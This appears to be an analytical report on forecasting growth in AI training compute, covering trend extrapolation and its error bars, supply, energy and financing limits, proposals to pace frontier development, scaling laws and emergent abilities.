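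To check that the slowdown was real, Epoch AI resampled its data 1,000 times and each time compared a straight line with one that changes slope. The line that changes slope did better in every sample. The size of the slowdown is less certain. Epoch AI left AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master out of the 4.2× figure because most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them lowers the recent rate to 3.3×.

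Epoch AI tentatively suggests that researchers before 2018 had far more compute available than they were using. Once they saw that larger models worked better, they could scale up quickly on modest clusters of chips. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which take longer to obtain. If this is right, the 2018 forecast was based on a one-time period of catching up rather than a lasting trend. Growth slowed in a similar way for language models. The compute used to train the largest of them grew about 10× a year on average between mid-2017 and May 2024, but only about 5× a year from mid-2020, when it caught up with the compute used to train the largest AI models of any kind.

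Epoch AI summarized the growth as 4–5× a year and tested that rate by projecting forward from GPT-3. The projection gave 1–3×10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023, against an estimated actual figure of 2×10²⁵, and 4–8×10²⁵ FLOP for Google's Gemini Ultra that December, against an estimated 5×10²⁵. The test was not independent, because Epoch AI had derived the rate partly from data that included those two models. Using only data from before June 2020, it found growth of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for the largest ones. Those rates put GPT-4 between about 8×10²⁴ and 7×10²⁵ FLOP. This ninefold range contains the estimated figure and is a fairer measure of what a forecaster could have known in 2020.

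### Chip sales and price-performance since 2023

Growth in the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also slowed, and more sharply. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated for Epoch AI in October 2026 that it had fallen from about 6× a year in 2023 to 2.5×. The faster growth followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the arrival of Nvidia's H100. Three more years at the 2023 rate would have multiplied the computing power sold per quarter by 216, compared with about 16 at the later rate.

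Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024 but cannot distinguish them from chance. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not reported sales of its new Rubin chips as of July 2026.

The choice of period can hide such a change. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the total stock of AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. This does not contradict the 2.5× figure, which is for quarterly sales rather than the stock. But a single rate for the whole period averages the surge with the slower growth that followed, so it hides the slowdown, which is what a forecaster most needs to know about.

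Growth in price-performance has sped up. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that the average dollar bought rose only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Extending the 6% rate from mid-2024 would have given a gain of about 9% by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply about 140%.

The average moves mainly when buyers switch to a new generation of chips, so a fitted growth rate means little unless the data cover several generations. Even Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year, averaged over three years, mostly reflects one such switch.

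### How well extrapolation has worked for other technologies

AI compute offers few independent test cases, so economists and physicists have tested trend extrapolation on many technologies. For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of records for each. Like Meng and colleagues in their study of energy costs, they used hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data available then.

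"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" compares six formulas for forecasting the cost of a technology. In the generalized form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. In Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls as a power of cumulative production, so it drops by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Nordhaus's formula, which combined the two, fitted past data well but forecast badly, so the paper left it out of the final comparison.

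Moore's law and Wright's law perform almost equally well because cumulative production grew exponentially for almost every technology in the dataset, which makes the two laws mathematically equivalent. They would diverge only if production growth changed. The difference matters for AI chips because a slowdown in chip purchases would slow the improvement in price-performance under Wright's law but not under Moore's law. The existing data provide little evidence about which law is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) found that the two usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them adds little confidence.

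In the study by Nagy and colleagues, the square root of the logarithmic forecast error rose steadily, by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead. For example, using data up to 2009, they forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Errors differed about ten times more between technologies than between formulas, so knowing how erratic a particular technology has been is more useful than choosing the best formula.

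Farmer and Lafond tested the approach again with a model that treats progress as a random walk. They kept the 53 of 66 technologies whose improvement was statistically significant. They then made 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years, each based on only the previous five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon as the model implied, but beyond about 11 years progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

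Farmer and Lafond's results support extrapolating price-performance more than training compute, because they studied the cost of making one unit of a product. Training compute also depends on how much companies choose to spend, and Epoch AI attributes most of its growth since 2010 to higher spending. No comparable study covers spending that has grown this fast on a single product.

### How forecast errors grow

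The random-walk model gives a formula for the uncertainty in an extrapolation. Let y be the logarithm (base 10) of compute in a given year, so that y rises by 1 when compute rises tenfold. Each year y increases by a fixed amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock n:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The shocks are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. They accumulate, so if compute jumps above the trend in one year, later growth continues from the higher level.

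A forecaster does not know μ and estimates it as the average yearly change over the past m years. The forecast for τ years ahead is then today's value plus τ times the estimated drift. Its error has two parts:

- **Future shocks.** There will be τ of them, each with variance σ². Variances of independent quantities add, so together they contribute τσ².
- **The error in the estimated drift.** The average of m past shocks has variance σ²/m. The forecast multiplies this error by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², giving τ²σ²/m.

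Past and future shocks are independent, so the two parts add:

variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Future shocks add to the variance of the forecast error in proportion to the horizon, while the error in the estimated drift adds to it in proportion to the horizon squared. The two contributions are equal when the horizon τ equals the length of the record m, and beyond that the drift error contributes more. Forecasts that look further ahead than the length of the record therefore quickly become unreliable.

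Consider a five-year forecast of training compute based on six past yearly changes that average 0.7 orders of magnitude, close to the current rate. The central forecast is 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 orders of magnitude, or about a 3,200-fold rise. If the standard deviation of the yearly changes, σ, is 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration, the variance of the forecast error is 0.04 × (5 + 25/6) = 0.37 and its standard deviation is 0.6. The forecast with a margin of one standard deviation is 3.5 ± 0.6 orders of magnitude, or roughly 800-fold to 12,600-fold.

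That range is too narrow for two reasons. Farmer and Lafond found that squared errors in real data were about twice as large as this formula implies. They could match them by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next. The formula also treats σ as known, when a forecaster must estimate it from the same six years. Their corrections for both problems widen the result:

| Assumption | Standard error, in orders of magnitude | Range for the five-year rise |
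|---|---|---|
| Independent shocks, σ known | 0.6 | 800× to 12,600× |
| Shocks partly carry over, σ known | 0.8 | 500× to 20,000× |
| Shocks partly carry over, σ estimated from six years | 1.0 | 320× to 32,000× |

The value of σ may also be too low. In Farmer and Lafond's data, converted to orders of magnitude, yearly shocks had a standard deviation of about 0.10 for transistors, 0.14 for hard disks and 0.17 for memory chips. These technologies improved by only 0.20 to 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, and faster-improving technologies tended to be more erratic. Farmer and Lafond's two fits of this relationship, extrapolated to a growth rate of 0.7, give a σ of 0.3 or 0.5, which would raise even the simplest error estimate from 0.6 to between 0.9 and 1.6. These values are rough, because no technology in the dataset improved that fast.

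### When the drift itself changes

All these error bars assume that the drift, μ, stays constant. The formula allows for a forecaster's uncertainty about μ, which more data would reduce, but not for changes in μ itself. If the true rate changes after the forecast, this adds an error that grows each year by the size of the change.

If growth in the example above falls from 0.7 to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year just after the forecast, compute rises by 2 orders of magnitude over five years instead of 3.5, or 100-fold instead of 3,200-fold. The simple formula gives a shortfall that large a chance of about 1 in 150. Even with the widest error bar in the table, the chance is only about 1 in 18.

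Farmer and Lafond's data include several technologies whose trends changed, and the errors they measured reflect these breaks. They concluded that breaks are not large or common enough to rule out forecasting. Compute for AI has had larger ones. Between 2023 and 2024, the growth rate of quarterly chip sales fell by about 0.38 orders of magnitude per year. That drop is larger than the entire rate of improvement in DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of their 53 technologies, which was 0.36 orders of magnitude per year.

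The random-walk model would also have forecast poorly after AlphaGo Zero. The model treats every shock as permanent, so a forecast made in late 2017 would have started from AlphaGo Zero's exceptional level and added the rapid growth of the preceding years. A line fitted through all the earlier systems would have treated AlphaGo Zero as a temporary outlier and come closer to GPT-3's training compute. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average for technology costs, especially over short horizons. But a record in training compute can reflect one company's decision to spend heavily on one project, whereas a product's cost reflects a whole industry.

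## What could slow the growth

Anyone who extends the compute trend assumes that growth will continue at about its recent rate. Whether it can depends on what has driven it so far. Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018, among the ten largest models at any time, into three sources that multiply together:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Share of the growth |
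|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 0.23 | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 0.18 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 0.15 | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6× a year. Epoch AI's direct estimate is 4.2×, and the two differ because researchers don't know all three figures for every model.

Of the three sources of growth, faster chips seem the least likely to stall in the next few years, but they also contribute the least. Longer training runs are close to an economic limit. Further growth would therefore depend mainly on using more chips, which requires buildings, electricity, factory output and money.

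### How long a training run can get

Training runs for frontier language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects them to stop lengthening when they reach around nine months. A developer who starts a very long run commits to the chips and methods available on the first day, while a competitor who starts later can use better ones and still finish at the same time.

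A small model shows where the limit comes from. Suppose that better chips and algorithms together raise the effective compute a fixed budget buys at a continuous rate r per year, and that the developer wants a finished model by a fixed date. A run of T years has to start T years before that date, with technology that is worse by a factor of e⁻ʳᵀ. The run therefore delivers effective compute in proportion to

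T × e⁻ʳᵀ

which is largest when T = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and price-performance 1.35× a year, so r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate. Its 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. On current trends, run length reaches the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

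Faster algorithmic progress shortens the best run length. At 6× a year, the newer estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite, the limit falls to 5.7 months. By the formula, the gains from a longer run also shrink well before the limit. Lengthening a run from 4.3 to 8.6 months doubles its FLOP but raises effective compute at the finishing date by only about a fifth, because the longer run has to start with older technology.

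If run length stopped growing and nothing replaced it, training compute would grow about 3.6× a year instead of 5×. Over five years, it would rise 580-fold instead of 3,125-fold. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, either by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several of them. Epoch AI also thinks engineers could add newly bought chips to a run already in progress. All of these options would make growth depend more on the supply of chips and places to run them.

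### Sites and electricity

The largest known AI data center is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). According to Epoch AI, its computing equipment draws 1,246 megawatts and has the capacity of 1.475 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven months. These rates are about 2.3× and 3.3× a year, so computing capacity per watt at the largest sites has grown roughly 1.4× a year.

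Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build, so most of the very large sites that could open by late 2028 are already visible in permits and satellite images. It expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Two projects, QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion, should then bring the record for largest site back to its trend by early 2028. Epoch AI judged the record unlikely to grow faster than 3.3× a year through 2028. However, the trend is based on only ten past records, and when Epoch AI added realistic measurement errors to them, the fitted rate ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× a year.

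A year without a new record could look like a slowdown when it is only a gap between large projects. The more lasting problem is that 3.3× growth is well below the 5× growth in training compute. Longer training runs have helped cover the difference, but once they stop lengthening, developers who want to stay on the 5× trend will have to train across several sites at once. Epoch AI notes that this is uncommon and that developers have demonstrated it only below frontier scale.

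Electricity supply has not stopped data center construction so far. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) put the data center capacity under construction worldwide at more than 23 gigawatts at the end of September 2025, about three quarters of it in the United States. That figure includes data centers with no AI chips. Companies can also run trained models in smaller locations, wherever power is available. Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and running models for users each took about a third of AI's electricity, so only part of the demand has to be concentrated in one place.

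Construction is ahead of at least one earlier projection. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolated that the leading system in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. Reaching 9 gigawatts by mid-2030 from Colossus 2 would take growth of about 1.7× a year, which is slower than the recent 2.3×.

### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines a processor, high-bandwidth memory that feeds it data, and advanced packaging that joins the two. A shortage of any one of them limits output. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces how the bottleneck has moved. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging, and Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all the packaging output of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, and the shortage eased within about a year.

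Memory then ran short. The same four companies used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, and the three major suppliers are effectively sold out. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Memory now makes up about two thirds of a chip's component cost, up from about half at the start of 2024, partly because each new chip carries more of it.

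AI companies can sometimes escape a shortage by outbidding other industries. This works best for processors, because the four chip designers took only about 12% of advanced processor output in 2025, according to Epoch AI, leaving plenty to buy away from makers of phones and computers. For memory, other buyers are already affected. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that the market researcher IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% this year, as supply agreements and AI orders take about half of memory capacity. Outbidding can't sustain growth indefinitely, because going from 12% of a market to 60% is a fivefold increase that can't be repeated.

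Beyond that point, factories have to expand, and the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, may be the hardest thing to increase. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, projects about 700 of these machines by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI chips, they could produce 390 to 430 gigawatts' worth between 2026 and 2031. The paper forecasts 370 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2031, up from about 30 at the start of 2026, with annual growth falling from 2.2× now to 1.25×.

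This forecast counts gigawatts, and computing capacity would grow faster than power capacity because newer chips do more computation per watt. If efficiency keeps improving 1.4× a year, computing capacity would grow about 2.3× a year on average over five years and about 1.8× in the fifth. The projected slowdown depends partly on the forecast's assumptions, especially the share of EUV capacity that goes to AI. Output can still jump in the short run. Google's chip partner Broadcom doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

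### Money

A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Most of the money so far has come from a few very large technology companies. Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations was growing 23%. It projected that their combined capital spending would exceed their operating cash around the third quarter of 2026, though Oracle had already reached that point and Microsoft would not until 2028.

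A company that crosses the line can keep building, because all five are profitable and can spend their savings, borrow or issue shares. But growth then depends increasingly on what outside investors believe about future revenue. AI revenue is growing quickly but is still small next to the spending. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026 and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Together that is less than a tenth of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, which Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts at $777 billion, although some of that spending is not for AI.

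Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, using Anthropic as a test case. Anthropic announced data center and chip projects when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and investors provided nearly $50 billion of debt for them. Anthropic did not need to have the cash, because companies set up for the purpose borrowed it, bought the chips or built the data centers, and will repay lenders from lease payments.

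The interest rates show how much lenders relied on other companies' guarantees. Lenders charge 5.75% on one $24 billion portion, which the chipmaker Broadcom partly guarantees and which they recover first in a default, and 8.5% on a $4.5 billion portion with neither protection. Broadcom and Google both profit from the deployment and both bear some of the loss if it fails. Anthropic is also one of the fastest-growing companies in history, so the case is weak evidence about whether lenders would finance a developer with ordinary growth, or Anthropic itself after a disappointing year.

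Computing capacity would grow more slowly if spending levelled off. Analysts expect spending to reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay at $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year through 2030, according to Vanguard. If the world's AI computing capacity grows 2.6× in 2026, purchases then follow this path, and price-performance keeps improving 1.49× a year, capacity would grow 2.3× in 2027, 1.9× in 2028 and about 1.6× in each of the next two years. By the end of 2030 it would be 12 times its level at the end of 2026, compared with 46 times if it kept growing 2.6× a year.

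Analysts' recent forecasts have been far too low, however. The Next Web (2026) reported that their consensus for spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. They may forecast flat spending after 2027 more because they are reluctant to extrapolate than because they have identified a limit.

### Data

Developers also need training data. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that natural text will run out at about the time growth in compute slows, between 2027 and 2029. It estimates that training compute would then grow three to four times more slowly, so progress on the scale of the six years after ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years.

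A shortage of text limits how useful a larger training run is more than how large it can be, because developers can also spend compute on images and video, on text that models generate, or on reasoning training, in which a model practices on problems with checkable answers. *Slowdown After 2028* questions the value of reasoning training, suggesting that it may mostly draw out abilities the model already has. In 2026, AI systems proved long-open theorems, which weakens that doubt, at least in fields where a computer can check the answer.

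### A 2024 projection against what companies have built

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether training compute could keep growing about 4× a year. It considered limits from electricity, chip manufacturing, data and a "latency wall," the minimum time chips need to pass results to one another during each training step. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. Electricity and chips looked like the tightest limits, and Epoch AI considered data center campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts possible by then.

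Colossus 2 passed the bottom of that range four years early. Training compute was also on track in 2025. Growth of 4× a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 gives about 5×10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, which matches the estimate for Grok 4. The same trend implies a run of 2×10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, but Grok 4's was still the largest known run at that point. This could be a slowdown or secrecy, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on the leading closed models have been limited since early 2025.

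Existing hardware would allow much larger training runs. If SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 2 for one run of 8.6 months, at a third of its top speed, the run would total about 10²⁸ FLOP, 20 times Grok 4's total. A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would need about 18 times as much capacity. If computing per watt keeps improving 1.4× a year, that capacity would require a site of roughly 5 gigawatts at the end of 2030, which is at the top of Epoch AI's range. The 2024 projection therefore still looks physically achievable, but only if one developer devotes the largest site in the world to a single model for most of a year.

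### The share limit

Even if every supplier keeps up, arithmetic sets another limit. When the leading developers' compute grows faster than the world's, their share of the total rises, and it can't rise past 100%. If a group of developers starts with share s₀, its compute grows by a factor g each year and the world's grows by a factor w, then after t years:

share = s₀ × (g ÷ w)ᵗ

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, or 6.1 million in total. In its May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI put the world's operating stock at about 16 million, assuming that chips take three months to go from sale to use. On these figures, OpenAI and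 Anthropic together had about 18% of the world's compute, and all five developers had 38%.

OpenAI's computing power has grown about 4× a year. The table applies that rate to each group and shows when it would hold half, and then all, of the world's stock of computing power. It gives dates for two cases: the world's stock grows 3× a year, as in 2025, or 2.6×, the more recent figure. The dates are calculated from these assumed rates and are not forecasts.

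| Group | Share at end of 2025 | Half, at 3× | All, at 3× | Half, at 2.6× | All, at 2.6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 18% | mid-2029 | late 2031 | spring 2028 | late 2029 |
| Five leading developers | 38% | end of 2026 | spring 2029 | summer 2026 | spring 2028 |

The row for all five is less reliable, because Epoch AI doesn't know how fast compute has grown at Google DeepMind and Meta's lab. A longer delay in installing chips would also shrink the operating stock to about 12 million and make every date earlier. In practice the two growth rates must meet well before the share reaches 100%, because companies also use AI chips for recommending videos and advertisements, for biology and for many smaller language models. They would therefore meet around 2028 to 2030, unless the leading developers slow down sooner. OpenAI may already be slowing down. It has forecast "low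 double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, and 12 gigawatts would mean power growth of about 2.5× a year, down from 3×.

For a while, developers can increase their share of computing power by taking over capacity from others. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's older Colossus 1 data center, and the hourly price of an AI chip has risen about 30% this year. A developer can also devote more of its own compute to its largest training run. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that pattern held, final runs used less than a quarter of the total, so putting everything into one run would make it about fourfold larger or somewhat more. OpenAI could do that only once, and it would have to stop serving customers and testing new ideas.

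Alternatively, growth in the world's stock of computing power could speed up to match the developers'. With price-performance improving 1.49× a year, 4× annual growth in computing power requires spending to rise about 2.7× a year. Starting from the $1 trillion that Epoch AI supposes for 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI considers growth at this pace possible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy. Otherwise, growth in the developers' computing power has to slow to the world's rate.

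### Deliberate slowdown

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that exponential growth will probably continue to 2030. It lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons growth might slow. Regulation is the hardest of these to forecast from engineering data, because it depends on a political decision.

Support for such a decision grew within the industry during 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes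 legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The proposals face opposition from people close to the government that would have to adopt them. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture," meaning rules that established companies shape to their own advantage.

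The waiting period would probably slow the growth of compute only modestly. If each year's new generation of models used five times the training compute of the last, and the wait halted all training, which is more than Amodei proposed, a delay of 60 to 90 days per generation would cut growth from 5× a year to between 3.6× and 4×. But developers could keep buying chips and preparing runs during the wait, so it would mainly affect how soon AI systems help to build their successors.

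A government power to block training could have a much larger effect on the biggest runs. Chip sales might continue on trend while the largest training run stayed the same size for years, and a forecaster who tracked only sales would miss the slowdown. The law's reach would depend on where the chips are. Europe 2031 forecasts that the United States will hold a little under 70% of the world's AI capacity in 2031. American legislation could therefore cover most of the world's compute, but developers elsewhere could continue unless their governments also acted.

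## Whether more compute reliably gives more capable AI

Even if compute grows as fast as anyone projects, a forecaster still has to estimate what abilities it will produce. Researchers know roughly how much a model's prediction errors shrink when developers train it with more compute, but they know much less about which abilities a given fall in error will bring.

### Scaling laws

Developers first put a language model through pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. Researchers measure its error with the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

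In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power law in compute, model size and data. For training compute C and a constant k, their fit was

L = k ÷ C^0.05

Each tenfold increase in compute divides the loss by 10^0.05, or about 1.12, wherever on the curve the model starts. Developers could therefore train small models, fit a line to the results and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

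In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a more detailed fit, which researchers call the Chinchilla scaling law after the model the team trained to test it:

L = E + a ÷ N^0.34 + b ÷ D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), D is the number of training tokens, and a and b are constants. E is the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest of the loss is called the reducible loss.

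Training compute is proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade a larger model against more data. At the best split, the two reducible terms stay in a fixed ratio as compute grows, which means that N^0.34 rises in proportion to D^0.28. Combining this with C ∝ N × D gives

L − E = c ÷ C^0.154, where 0.154 = (0.34 × 0.28) ÷ (0.34 + 0.28)

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to increase model size faster than data, as *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes. Under the later Chinchilla fit, the two should grow at nearly the same rate, so developers who had followed the earlier advice had trained models that were too large for their data. Their curve was smooth and predictable, yet developers could have trained better models with the same compute.

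With an exponent of 0.154, halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times as much compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for Chinchilla scaling. If compute grows 5× a year, it increases that much in 2.8 years. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.95, of which 1.70 is irreducible. With 90 times the compute, its reducible loss falls from 0.25 to 0.125, but its total loss falls only 6%, to about 1.83.

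Both fits describe how developers improved models until about 2023. Pre-training is now only the first stage, and much of the recent improvement has come from later training and from letting finished models reason at length. Even for pre-training, Genewein and colleagues say scaling laws are highly predictive only over a limited range, and they cite cases where the simple versions fail.

### Diminishing returns

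The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord set out the pessimistic reading of these curves in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, halving the total loss takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much compute. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the model size as the 13th. Computer scientists would rarely consider a problem with such exponents tractable. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and Ord remarks that anyone would expect a perceptible improvement from 70 times the resources. Better algorithms divide the compute required by about three each year, but they do not change the shape of the curve, so the next improvement still takes the same multiple of compute as before.

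Some of the gap between a million-fold and 90-fold arises because Ord's million-fold figure is for halving the total loss, part of which no amount of compute can remove, while the 90-fold figure is for halving only the reducible part. A 70-fold increase in compute brings the reducible loss down to about 52% of its previous level, so each of those GPT generations came close to halving it. The irreducible loss also explains why the Chinchilla curve bends away from a straight line on a log-log plot, which Ord counts against the results, since a power law plus a constant bends in exactly this way.

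The essay *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* argues that returns to scale have always diminished, so "diminishing returns" should mean results worse than the known power laws predict. Ord would accept much of this, since he calls the laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling."

The more important reply is that small falls in loss produced large gains in usefulness. Ord agrees that GPT-3's text was qualitatively better than GPT-2's and showed signs of concepts that were beyond GPT-2. He also allows that the financial returns to better models may grow much faster than their accuracy. A company can rationally pay 70 times as much for a modest fall in loss if customers will pay for work that the older model could not do.

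The steepness matters to a forecaster mainly because it makes progress depend on continued exponential growth. If growth in training compute fell from 0.7 to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, halving the reducible loss would take 4.9 years instead of 2.8.

### From error to ability

A predictable loss would be enough for forecasting if each level of loss came with a known set of abilities. Fogelson and colleagues describe a simple model that shows why it doesn't. Suppose a task requires T correct tokens in a row, the model's mistakes are independent, and L is its reducible loss per token. The model then gets each token right with probability e^(−L), so

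chance of completing the task = e^(−L × T)

The table applies this formula to a hypothetical model whose reducible loss starts at 0.08. Each row has 90 times the compute of the row above, and therefore half the reducible loss.

| Training compute | Reducible loss per token | Success on a 10-token answer | Success on a 100-token answer | Longest answer with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.08 | 45% | 0.03% | 9 tokens |
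| 90× | 0.04 | 67% | 2% | 17 tokens |
| 8,100× | 0.02 | 82% | 14% | 35 tokens |
| 729,000× | 0.01 | 90% | 37% | 69 tokens |
| 66 million× | 0.005 | 95% | 61% | 139 tokens |

The loss halves at every step, but the chance of getting the short answer right rises steadily while the chance of getting the long one right goes from near zero to better than even. A forecaster who knew the loss exactly would still need to know T, and nobody knows the equivalent of T for writing a legal brief or running an experiment. The formula also leaves out much about real models. They can notice and correct mistakes, and their loss on general text may differ from their loss on the task at hand. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a case in which two models predicted text equally well but performed very differently on the tasks researchers then gave them.

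### Sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that on some tasks, models perform no better than chance up to a certain scale and then well above it. They called such abilities emergent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialized coding tasks among them. If such jumps were common, forecasters could tell little about the next model's abilities from a smooth compute curve.

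Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the researchers' choice of metric had created the jumps. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer that is almost right. On a test of 50 questions with 100-token answers, the smallest model in the table would almost certainly score zero and the next would get about one answer right. A reader would see no progress until the third row, even though the probability of getting each token right rises from each model to the next. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, the claimed jumps became smooth curves.

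Later work accepted this for many cases but not all. Du and colleagues' *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested saved copies of models from different stages of training on two large multiple-choice exams, measuring accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and another continuous score. On all three measures, performance rose above chance only after the pre-training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that models with lower loss have and models with higher loss lack. This definition helps forecasters only a little, because they can use compute to predict when the loss will reach a given level, but researchers find the level that matters for an ability by watching a model cross it.

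Chance also affects whether a model learns a skill. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined small models trained to add numbers and tested them on numbers of lengths not used in training. Even on a continuous error score, the results fell into two clusters, runs that had learned the skill and runs that had not. The survey of emergent abilities reports that individual runs can improve suddenly while the average across many runs rises gradually. Developers usually train their largest model only once, so the average is little help in predicting how that model will perform.

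*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes checks for any claim of a sudden ability: use a continuous score where possible, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, and look for measurements inside the model that change before the visible jump. These checks can show that an ability developed gradually, but the jump is still real for users, because a program with 97% of its tokens right is no use to them if it doesn't run.

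### From compute to the capabilities index

Averaging over many benchmarks smooths out the jumps on each one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the benchmark's slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4. As capability rises from 140 to 150 on the index, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper one.

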